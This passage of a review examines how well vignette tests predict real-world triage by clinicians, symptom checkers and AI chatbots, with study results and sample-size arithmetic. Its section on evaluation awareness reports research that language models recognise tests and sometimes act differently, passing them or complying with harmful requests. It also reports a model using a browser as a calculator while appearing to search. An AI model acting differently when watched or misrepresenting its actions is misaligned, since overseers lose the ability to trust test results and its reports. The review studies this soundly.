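| Intermediate actions (out of 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The doctors carried out 55% of the obligatory actions at work and 72% in the test, so at work they often left out actions they knew to take. But less than half of the 27 actions they added in the test were obligatory, and about two-fifths were superfluous. They worked at about the same pace in both settings, roughly one and a half actions a minute, so the extra actions came with longer consultations.

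Test scores did not show which doctors did most at work, as they would have if every doctor had improved by the same amount. The correlation between a doctor's total scores in the two settings was −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 34 doctors, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.3. With only four cases per doctor, chance differences between visits could also have hidden some of a real relationship.

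Rethans and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between doctors' behaviour in the test and in ordinary work, using a measure that combined consultation length with the share of actions that were obligatory. Consultation length alone had a correlation of 0.49 and the share of obligatory actions alone only 0.08, so the combined result may mainly show that doctors who are quick in a test are also quick in ordinary work.

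Using these results to adjust a triage score would be a mistake. The researchers counted actions and did not assess whether the doctor reached the right decision. The Dutch telephone centre that asked twice as many obligatory questions as average did not give better advice than the others. Some of the shortfall at work was also reasonable. It was largest for the diabetes check, which the doctors said they would normally spread over several appointments. A triage nurse cannot do the same, because the nurse has to decide during the call.

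### Vignettes, actors and medical records

Doctors do not always perform better in a known test. Rethans and van Boven (1987), in *Simulated patients in general practice*, sent actors with symptoms of a urinary infection to 48 general practitioners, and two months later gave the same doctors the case in writing. The overall scores were similar, but in a more detailed analysis the doctors did significantly better with the actors. They also proposed more unnecessary actions on paper, where adding a test does not take the time it would at work.

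*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) reports a larger comparison at two American veterans' clinics. Twenty doctors each saw eight cases played by unannounced actors and answered vignettes that matched those cases exactly. The researchers also scored the doctors' records of those visits. The doctors met 76.2% of the quality criteria according to the actors, 71.0% according to the vignettes and 65.6% according to the records. *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation* reports the same order for preventive care by 71 doctors, with scores of 57%, 54% and 46%.

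The low scores for records suggest that studies of real patients may understate what doctors do if they rely on records, because a doctor may ask a question and never write down the answer. UCSF (2004) announced results from a follow-up with 116 doctors, in which computer vignettes again matched the actors' reports more closely than records did.

These averages are close, but individual doctors' scores can still be wrong. A Chinese study, *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, compared individual scores. Actors made 720 unannounced visits to clinics in seven provincial capitals, and the staff they had seen later assessed the same cases on a computer. The researchers could match only 146 pairs of scores. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement was 0.37 for taking the patient's history, 0.27 for physical examination and −0.03 for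 laboratory tests and scans.

Other research points towards higher scores on paper. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* points to mounting evidence that doctors describe more thorough care for a hypothetical patient than they give to real ones. Watching them at work does not fully solve the problem, since *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries of Eastern Europe* notes that they change what they do under observation, though this effect may fade with time. (Social scientists call it the Hawthorne effect.)

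Researchers used incognito patients to avoid both difficulties. The doctor does ordinary work, and the actor knows exactly what the doctor asked and did. The method suits telephone triage well. In the study by Derkx and colleagues, none of the 17 Dutch centres noticed a fake call. In the Belgian tests of SALOMON and 1733, by contrast, the people answering the phone knew about the test, so their scores may be closer to competence than to performance.

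### Do chatbots recognise a test?

A chatbot has no reputation to protect, but it may still pick up signs of a test in the text. Research on this usually starts from *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025), in which nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test or from real use. The measure was the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best result as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out tasks with tools.

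Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found an even sharper contrast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations. It labelled as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations from each group of standard tests, and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

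The ChatGPT Health prompts had four lettered options and a request for a confidence figure, so they look much like an exam. A current model could probably identify them as a test if asked. No published study appears to have examined whether chatbots recognise triage vignettes, or medical prompts in general, as tests, or whether recognition changes the urgency they advise. Fraile Navarro and colleagues mention recognition as a possible influence on triage scores but did not test it.

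A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while answering a patient. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes the same objection to asking a model afterwards.

Reading a model's answers doesn't settle whether it suspects a test either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked inside six open-weight models for a signal that separates test prompts from real ones. It found one in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test. The strength of the signal barely predicted which answers contained such a sign. The real prompts came from ordinary chats and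 the test prompts from published benchmarks, so the signal may partly reflect differences in style.

### Does recognition change the answers?

The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns safety tests, which check whether a model deceives people or helps with harmful requests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect a test. They may try to pass the test, or comply more readily with a harmful request because no real harm seems likely. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

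Other results suggest that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which the compliance rates of only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% depending on whether the models seemed to be under observation. It also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or deleting a model's written remarks about a test had at most small effects on its answers.

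Triage falls between these two kinds of test. It has a right answer, like a test of ability, but a model may also treat a possible emergency as a question of safety, so it is unclear which way its answers would shift, if at all, in a known test. A model that treats the case as a test of caution might send more patients to hospital, while one that treats it as an exam question might try to find the expected letter. People can be unpredictable too. The 1733 researchers had to exclude an operator who gave wrong answers on purpose.

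Fraile Navarro and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether models triage differently when they recognise a test. They removed the answer instructions, the most obvious signs of an exam, from the ChatGPT Health vignettes. Across the same 360 combinations of model and vignette, accuracy was 81.4% with the instructions and 80.6% without. This is evidence against a large effect of recognition on overall accuracy. Under-triage of emergencies was about twice as common without the instructions, which could be due to recognition or to the change from letter answers to free text. The models may also have recognised the vignettes as a test from their tidy wording alone.

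Replaying real conversations is a closer equivalent of the incognito caller. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had allowed OpenAI to use, removed identifying details and everything after a chosen user message, and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for the real conversations. To use this method for triage, researchers would still have to decide how urgent each user's problem was.

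### The model and the product

A nurse is the same person in a test and on a shift, but researchers testing a chatbot often test a different system from the one the public uses. Many send their prompts to a model through a programming interface, which leaves out much of what the consumer product adds. The product has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and the user does not see. The chatbot may also use its memory of earlier conversations or linked medical records.

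In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the researchers wrote a system prompt that defined the four urgency levels and asked for a label, a rationale, a summary of the risk, a next step and a confidence rating. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used no system prompt in their larger experiment. They could not include ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in their region.

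These differences could make a chatbot's triage better or worse. A linked record showing type 1 diabetes might help it identify a danger the user has not mentioned. But normal results in the same record might lead it to underestimate the danger, as they apparently did in some of ChatGPT Health's answers about ketoacidosis.

OpenAI's forecasts show how much a model's behaviour can differ from that of the product built on it. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The least accurate was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. They expected this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it occurred in 35.2, about 21 times as many.

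To find the cause of the errors, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with the same model, which also kept the kind of user the same. Much of the largest errors remained, and that part must have come from differences between the replay system and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The browser habit depends on a tool, and advice about a headache may depend less on such differences. Still, OpenAI could examine its own product, which outside researchers usually cannot do.

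Similar overall scores would not prove that testing a model can replace testing a product. On the plainest variants of the 60 vignettes, ChatGPT Health triaged 80.0% of cases correctly, and the six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested averaged 81.8%. Yet only ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma case that included measurements.

### A product that changes without notice

The ChatGPT Health test used the real product, which the company can change at any time. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the four textbook emergencies in late January 2026, more than two weeks after the main test. In the peer review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they acknowledge that these results may come from a different build of the model. The perfect score could therefore reflect easier cases, a better model or both. Rerunning the asthma vignettes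 alongside the textbook emergencies would help to separate these explanations.

A version name does not guarantee stable behaviour either. Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehaviour over time and found that they typically varied more while one model was in use than they changed when a new model replaced it. Updates to the system prompt and shifts in what people asked may both have contributed. Telephone protocols also change, as 1733 did after its first tests, but a service can tell researchers when it revised its protocol. A chatbot's published error rate needs at least a date, and preferably regular retesting on a few vignettes.

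### Fatigue, queues and thinking time

Rethans later helped to develop the Cambridge Model, which explains a doctor's performance as a product of competence, personal influences such as health, and system influences such as the time available. Several of these have no direct counterpart in a chatbot, which does not tire during a night shift or ask fewer questions because other callers are waiting. In the Danish study of callers with abdominal pain, under-triage was about twice as common at night. If tired or hurried staff caused that increase, we have no reason to expect it from a chatbot, although people who write at night may have different problems from those who write by day.

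Many models can do more or less reasoning before they answer, which is partly equivalent to having more or less time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues set five of the six models in their larger experiment to a high level of reasoning, which a consumer product may not use by default. This resembles the Dutch examination, where doctors could take as long as they liked. The higher setting made no obvious difference to the scores on the original prompts. GPT-5.4, at a very high setting, was right in 80.8% of cases, and GPT-5.3 Instant, which has no such setting, was right in 81.7%.

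## AI triage tested on real patients and their messages

Some studies are only partly scripted. They use messages written by real patients, let people seeking care use the system themselves, or find out what happened to people after the advice. None yet shows how often a current public chatbot under-triages people who have an emergency.

### Messages that patients wrote

In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested six language models on 300 messages from HealthCareMagic, a website where patients write to doctors. The models sorted each message into self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24–48 hours, or emergency care. The table shows the four leading models, each with the number of worked examples in the prompt that gave it its best overall score.

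| Model | Emergencies sent to emergency care | Urgent messages and emergencies sent at least to urgent review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 of 26 (65%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 of 26 (62%) | 62 of 63 (98%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 of 26 (58%) | 59 of 63 (94%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 26 (42%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |

Even the best model missed about a third of the emergencies. GPT-4o-mini under-triaged 5.3% of all the messages, but 38% of the emergencies. Over-triage also seems to have been common. When two models both classified a message as needing urgent review, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

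None of the four models made a severe error, which Zhou and Li define as a level at least two steps too low. They warn that this does not guarantee safety, because the set contains only 26 emergencies. No severe errors in 26 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. (The paper gives a confidence interval of 0% to 0%, but it comes from resampling the same cases, which cannot produce an error that never occurred.) The definition is also lenient. It would not have counted any of ChatGPT Health's 33 missed emergencies as severe, because in each case the advice was one step below emergency care, a wait of up to two days.

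The reference standard is also weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the messages first, and two researchers then reviewed the labels and changed 38% of them, but no clinician checked the result. Zhou and Li also used keywords to find more emergencies, which probably favoured those that are easy to recognise.

In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) gave language models two patient messages at a time and asked which was more urgent. They used 566 pairs of real messages from a US hospital's portal, a secure website where patients write to their doctors, and 435 pairs that clinical experts had written in the same style. Each message came with a patient's medical record. Four models without special training chose correctly in 61% to 72% of the expert-written pairs and 66% to 70% of the real ones. Three of them did one to seven percentage points better on the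 real messages, and the fourth did four points worse.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of real and written messages, and it shows no consistent gap. But the standards differed, because experts compared the written messages directly, while an AI model inferred the urgency of the real ones from the clinician's reply. The test also doesn't measure the rate of under-triage, because a model can rank two messages correctly and still underestimate the urgency of both.

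Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, gave the models transcripts of 1,057 recorded conversations between patients and triage nurses at three South Korean emergency departments. For each conversation, the models chose level 3, 4 or 5 on a five-level scale. Lee and colleagues counted level 3 as urgent and compared the models' choices with the level the nurse had assigned, which they treated as correct.

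| Model, without examples in the prompt | Urgent patients under-triaged | Non-urgent patients over-triaged | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 77% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 57% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 11% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 33% | 26.9% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can triage accurately from real conversations, but the overall scores are poor evidence for this. Nurses had rated 72.0% of the patients as urgent, so a model that called everyone urgent would have matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score. Gemini 2.5 Flash did distinguish urgent from non-urgent patients, though it missed a third of the urgent ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash's under-triage rate fell from 89% to 44% with a prompt that included three examples and an instruction to avoid under-triage when in doubt.

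Even these real conversations did not contain everything the nurse knew. In 36 cases, the three best models all chose a less urgent level than the nurse. Lee and colleagues attributed three of these disagreements to errors by the nurse and 33 to errors by the models. In 12 of the 33, another clinic or hospital had referred the patient, but nobody mentioned this in the conversation. The models also tended to over-triage minor injuries when the patient mentioned pain or bleeding.

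Other researchers use clinicians' records of real patients. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) tested two triage tools on 10,030 emergency cases from a hospital database. A prompted language model under-triaged 13.1% of cases and over-triaged 29.5%. A version with added rules under-triaged 29.8% and over-triaged 27.4%. Both did worst with patients at the most urgent of the five levels. The simpler tool gave 67.1% of these patients too low a level, and the version with rules did so for 85.1%. Almost all of the simpler tool's errors with these patients were by one level. Such an error affects who is treated first in a hospital, but it matters much less to someone at home who should go to the hospital in either case. The version with rules failed more seriously, putting 45.1% of these patients at level 3 or a less urgent level.

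### Vignettes in patients' own words

The best-known attempt to measure the gap between textbook vignettes and patients' own descriptions is by Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*. They randomly chose 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, with quotas for the kinds of symptoms people enter into symptom checkers (apps that ask about symptoms and recommend a level of care). They corrected only typing errors and units. Two physicians decided whether each case needed emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. Five language models then triaged these posts and 45 older vignettes that clinicians had written from textbooks and similar sources.

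The models date from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison is still useful. The numbers of cases in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

| Correct level | Right on textbook vignettes | Right on patients' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 66.7% (15 cases) | 50.0% (2 cases) |
| Non-emergency care | 88.0% (15 cases) | 95.3% (30 cases) |
| Self-care | 18.7% (15 cases) | 6.2% (13 cases) |
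| All | 57.8% (45 cases) | 67.6% (45 cases) |

The models scored ten percentage points higher on the patients' posts, almost entirely because of the case mix. Two-thirds of the posts called for non-emergency care, the level at which the models were most accurate. With the same mix of cases and the same accuracy at each level, the models would have scored (2 × 66.7% + 30 × 88.0% + 13 × 18.7%) ÷ 45, or 67.0%, on the textbook set. The patients' wording and any other differences would then account for a gap of less than one point.

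Accuracy for emergencies fell from 66.7% to 50.0%, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the 50.0% comes from ten answers about two posts. The study therefore cannot show whether language models miss more emergencies when patients describe them in their own words.

Laypeople also triaged both sets, and the case mix again explains most of the small rise in their average, from 60.9% to 62.4%. It explains much less of the rise for the 12 symptom checkers, which were right in 48.9% of the textbook vignettes and 67.8% of the posts. The change in mix alone would have raised their score only to about 52%. The scoring was also more generous for the posts, because two students entered each one and a result counted as correct if either student obtained it. Only one person had entered the textbook vignettes, for an earlier study.

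The rankings also changed. Drugs.com's symptom checker fell from first place to seventh, and NHS 111's rose from eighth to joint first. Among the language models, GPT-4 stayed at least joint first and Llama 2 rose from fifth to second, but the models' scores on the posts were so close that their order means little.

Even these posts are tidier than what a chatbot receives. Kopka and colleagues removed posts that were too long, then reviewed 526 of the rest and excluded 423, for reasons such as too little detail, the need for a picture, or an earlier visit to a doctor about the same symptoms. These exclusions suit a test in which the system has to answer at once, but they also remove the messages for which a good triager would have to ask the most questions. A follow-up paper, *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, uses test theory to select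 a smaller set from the 45 cases. This may make the test better at comparing systems, but choosing cases by how well they work in a test moves the set further from a random sample of patients.

Researchers can also choose real cases because they were triaged incorrectly. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* describes a test on vignettes based on patients whose incorrect triage had been reported to regulators. The symptom checker's advice was accurate in 91% of the vignettes and safe in 94%. This is encouraging for cases that another triager had got wrong, but it does not show that the symptom checker is better than the original triagers. A fair comparison would also need cases that they got right, because the software might get some of those wrong.

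### Patients who used the tool themselves

Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of advice on whether and where to seek care. Four tested language models, but none of those four had patients enter their own symptoms. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies with real primary care patients published up to November 2025. They found four, all of symptom checkers that follow fixed rules rather than use machine learning or generative AI.

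The table shows those four studies and a larger Swiss one, *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (Meer, Rahm and colleagues, 2024). All five predate 2025.

| Study | Patients with a usable comparison | Standard | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2018 | 126 | Telephone nurse | 11% | 8% |
| United States, 2020 (COVID-19 only) | 16 who went to an emergency department | Visit within 48 hours | 2 of 16 | – |
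| Canada, 2021 | 581 | Physicians | 2%, potentially harmful errors only | 27% in emergency departments, 7% in primary care |
| Finland, 2024 | 877 | Nurse | 17.2% | 29% |
| Switzerland, 2024 | 2,543 | Panels of physicians | 0–0.2%, potentially hazardous errors only | 17.7% |

Under-triage rates range from zero to 17%, but the studies define under-triage too differently to show which tool was safest. The Finnish study counted every recommendation less urgent than the nurse's as under-triage, but classed most of these as harmless and so 97.6% of the tool's recommendations as safe. Its under-triage rate might have been far lower under the Swiss definition.

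In the Canadian study, *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* (Chan, Lai and colleagues, 2021), the same software over-triaged 27% of patients in emergency departments and 7% of those in primary care. Chan and colleagues suggest that the hospital patients reported more severe symptoms. If so, a symptom checker's error rate depends on where researchers recruit its users, even when all of them are real patients describing their own symptoms.

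Meer and colleagues had the most patients. They decided in advance to consider the symptom checker safe if they could be 95% confident that it gave potentially hazardous advice to fewer than 1% of patients. Panels of physicians reviewed its recommendations in three stages. The experts on the last panel never unanimously judged the under-triage likely or rather likely to cause harm, but a majority did in four cases. The upper confidence limits for unanimous and majority judgements were 0.12% and 0.36%, both below the 1% limit. The first author founded and runs the company that makes the software, though an independent statistician analysed the data.

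The 1% limit applies to all patients, most of whom may not have been in danger. If one in 20 (an invented figure) had a dangerous condition, that would be about 127 people, and the four hazardous errors would be about 3% of them, with an upper limit of about 7%. If emergencies were rare enough, a service could pass Meer and colleagues' test while missing a substantial share of them.

### A chatbot in an urgent care clinic

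A more recent study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's research chatbot AMIE, a language model, at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments typed answers to its questions up to five days before seeing a doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the chatbot seemed likely to cause harm.

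No conversation had to be stopped. The physician added something three times, to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct a mistake about the date of an operation. Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed the patients' records to establish each final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. It was at the top of the list for 55.

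These results are evidence that a chatbot can take a useful history from real patients, but they do not show how often it under-triages them. Clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, so a chatbot that never recognised emergencies could have done well. The study also excluded people who had mental health complaints, were known to be pregnant or had only a phone to type on. Even for harm in general, having no stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

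AMIE also comes closest to being a chatbot tested with both actors and patients. In earlier simulated consultations, it had matched or outperformed primary care doctors in diagnostic reasoning. In the clinic, evaluators who did not know the source rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The change in results might be due to differences between actors and patients, but the doctors in the clinic could also examine the patient and had AMIE's transcript, and the system had changed since the simulations. The researchers also switched to a faster model during the clinic study, after 50 conversations.

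The most urgent patients are missing from other studies too. Lee and colleagues left out patients in the top two levels of the Korean scale because asking for consent could have delayed treatment. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's triage scores with physicians' for 138 patients in Riyadh, but excluded anyone who needed immediate resuscitation. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the studies with the most realistic patients provide little evidence about the most serious error, failing to recognise an emergency.

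Data on patient outcomes are even scarcer. Alamoudi and colleagues found no study that followed patients over a long period or formally classified the severity of harm. The American COVID-19 study came closest, by checking whether patients went to an emergency department within 48 hours. More than half of the patients the tool directed there did not go. The tool may have over-triaged them, they may have ignored good advice, or they may have gone somewhere the researchers could not see.

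No published study appears to have compared a current chatbot's under-triage rate on vignettes with its rate on real people seeking care. The closest evidence comes from tests of the Belgian protocols SALOMON and 1733 on scripted callers and on patients. Bean and colleagues had people consult the model, but those people were acting out vignettes.

### Four designs that could link the two

Replaying recorded calls is the easiest place to start, since many telephone services already record them. With the callers' consent, researchers could give a chatbot the transcript of a call whose outcome they know and a vignette based on the same call, then compare its answers. But because a nurse has already asked the questions, the transcript tests only how the chatbot interprets the answers, and the nurse's choice of questions may hint at what the nurse suspected. If researchers gave the chatbot only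 the caller's opening words, it could ask its own questions, but the recording would contain no answer to anything the nurse did not ask.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripted conversations over several turns, which solve that problem because the researchers prepare the patient's answers beforehand. A script based on a real call and the patient's later records would contain more plausible answers than one an expert invented. The scripted patient would still answer more questions than many real patients, who may stop replying after the second.

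Incognito users could type these scripts into the live chatbot without answer letters or other signs of an exam. Unlike an incognito phone call, this would not keep a nurse from a real patient. But a new account has no earlier conversations or linked records, so the test could not show how the chatbot responds to someone whose medical history it already has.

Following up outcomes requires people who agree to share both their chatbot conversations and their medical records. The conversations would contain advice given in ordinary use, and later diagnoses could help to show who had needed urgent care. But people who agree may be healthier or more careful than those who refuse, and anyone who died after bad advice cannot agree. A health service that offers its own chatbot is better placed to follow up outcomes because it can identify its users and may already hold their records. According to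 Alamoudi and colleagues, England announced a national rollout of AI triage through the NHS App in 2026, before anyone had published a prospective evaluation of its safety. Such an evaluation could use linked records, as Sexton and colleagues did for NHS 111 calls.

### Converting a vignette score into an estimate

Suppose researchers collect 300 real conversations in which the user needed emergency care. Someone who has not seen the chatbot's advice writes a vignette with the relevant facts from each conversation, and the same chatbot triages the vignette. The figures are invented.

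| | Right in the real conversation | Wrong in the real conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the vignette | 204 | 36 | 240 |
| Wrong on the vignette | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 219 | 81 | 300 |

Sensitivity is 80% on the vignettes and 73% in real use. With 300 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for this seven-point difference runs from about 2 to 12 points. The pairs also make it possible to convert another vignette score:

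sensitivity in real use = v × a + (1 − v) × b

Here v is the sensitivity on vignettes, a is the share of real conversations the chatbot gets right when it gets the matching vignette right, and b is the share it gets right when it gets the vignette wrong. In the example, a is 204 ÷ 240, or 85%, and b is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. If an updated chatbot scored 90% on the same vignettes and a and b stayed the same, its estimated sensitivity in real use would be 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 25%, or 79%. Subtracting seven points from its vignette score would give 83%, which is too high.

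The difference between a and b shows how useful the vignettes are. If both were 73%, the chatbot would do equally well with real users whether or not it solved their vignettes, so vignette scores could not predict how well it does in real use. A reader who had only the two totals, 80% and 73%, could not tell this situation from the one in the table.

The conversion fails when a or b changes. If an update taught the chatbot to ask better questions without improving its answers to complete vignettes, its vignette score would stay at 80%, but a might rise from 85% to 95%. Real sensitivity would then be 81%, while the conversion would still give 73%. If the vignettes became part of a model's training data, a risk that Kopka and colleagues raise for any published set, the chatbot would score higher on them without helping users any better, and the conversion would overestimate real sensitivity.

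A change in the users or their emergencies would also make the conversion less reliable. The values of a and b are averages over the emergencies in the study, and they may differ a lot between a head injury that a parent forgets to mention and a stroke that anyone would describe. A conversion based on patients who write to a clinic's portal might not work for people who ask a general chatbot at night. The test format must also stay the same, because switching from free text to forced choice can change v by itself. Figures from a paired study of one chatbot could therefore be used to convert the 52% under-triage rate in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* only if that study used similar emergencies, prompts and users. Over-triage would need its own conversion, from pairs in which the user did not need urgent care.

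### How many emergencies a study would need

If a chatbot misses a share p of emergencies, the chance that it misses none of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a chatbot misses none, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small p, the limit is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A limit of 1% therefore requires about 300 emergencies without a miss. If one message in 100 describes an emergency, researchers have to collect about 30,000 messages to find 300.

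| Emergencies missed in the study | Emergencies needed for an upper limit of 1% | Messages, if 1 in 100 is an emergency | Messages, if 1 in 1,000 is an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 47,300 | 473,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 62,800 | 628,000 |

It would be unwise to plan a study that can succeed only if the chatbot misses no emergencies. If a chatbot misses 0.5% of emergencies, half the permitted rate, a study of 299 emergencies has a 78% chance of recording at least one miss and so failing to show that the chatbot meets the limit.

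No study of AI triage on patients' own messages comes close to these numbers. Zhou and Li's study had 26 emergencies, and the posts collected by Kopka and colleagues apparently included two. The main obstacle is the time it takes to decide which messages describe emergencies. There is enough text, since the HealthCareMagic collection contains more than 110,000 usable messages, but at one minute each, a clinician would need 500 hours to read 30,000 messages once. A single reading would also be a poor standard for the difficult ones.

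Researchers could save time by searching for warning words and having clinicians read only the messages that contain them, but this could hide the errors they are looking for. Suppose the search finds 270 of 300 emergencies, and the chatbot gets all of these right but misses six of the other 30. The chatbot's true miss rate is 2%, but the researchers would report no misses in 270 emergencies, with an upper limit of 1.1%. Clinicians could also read a random tenth of the messages without warning words, but those would contain only about three emergencies, too few to reveal the problem reliably.
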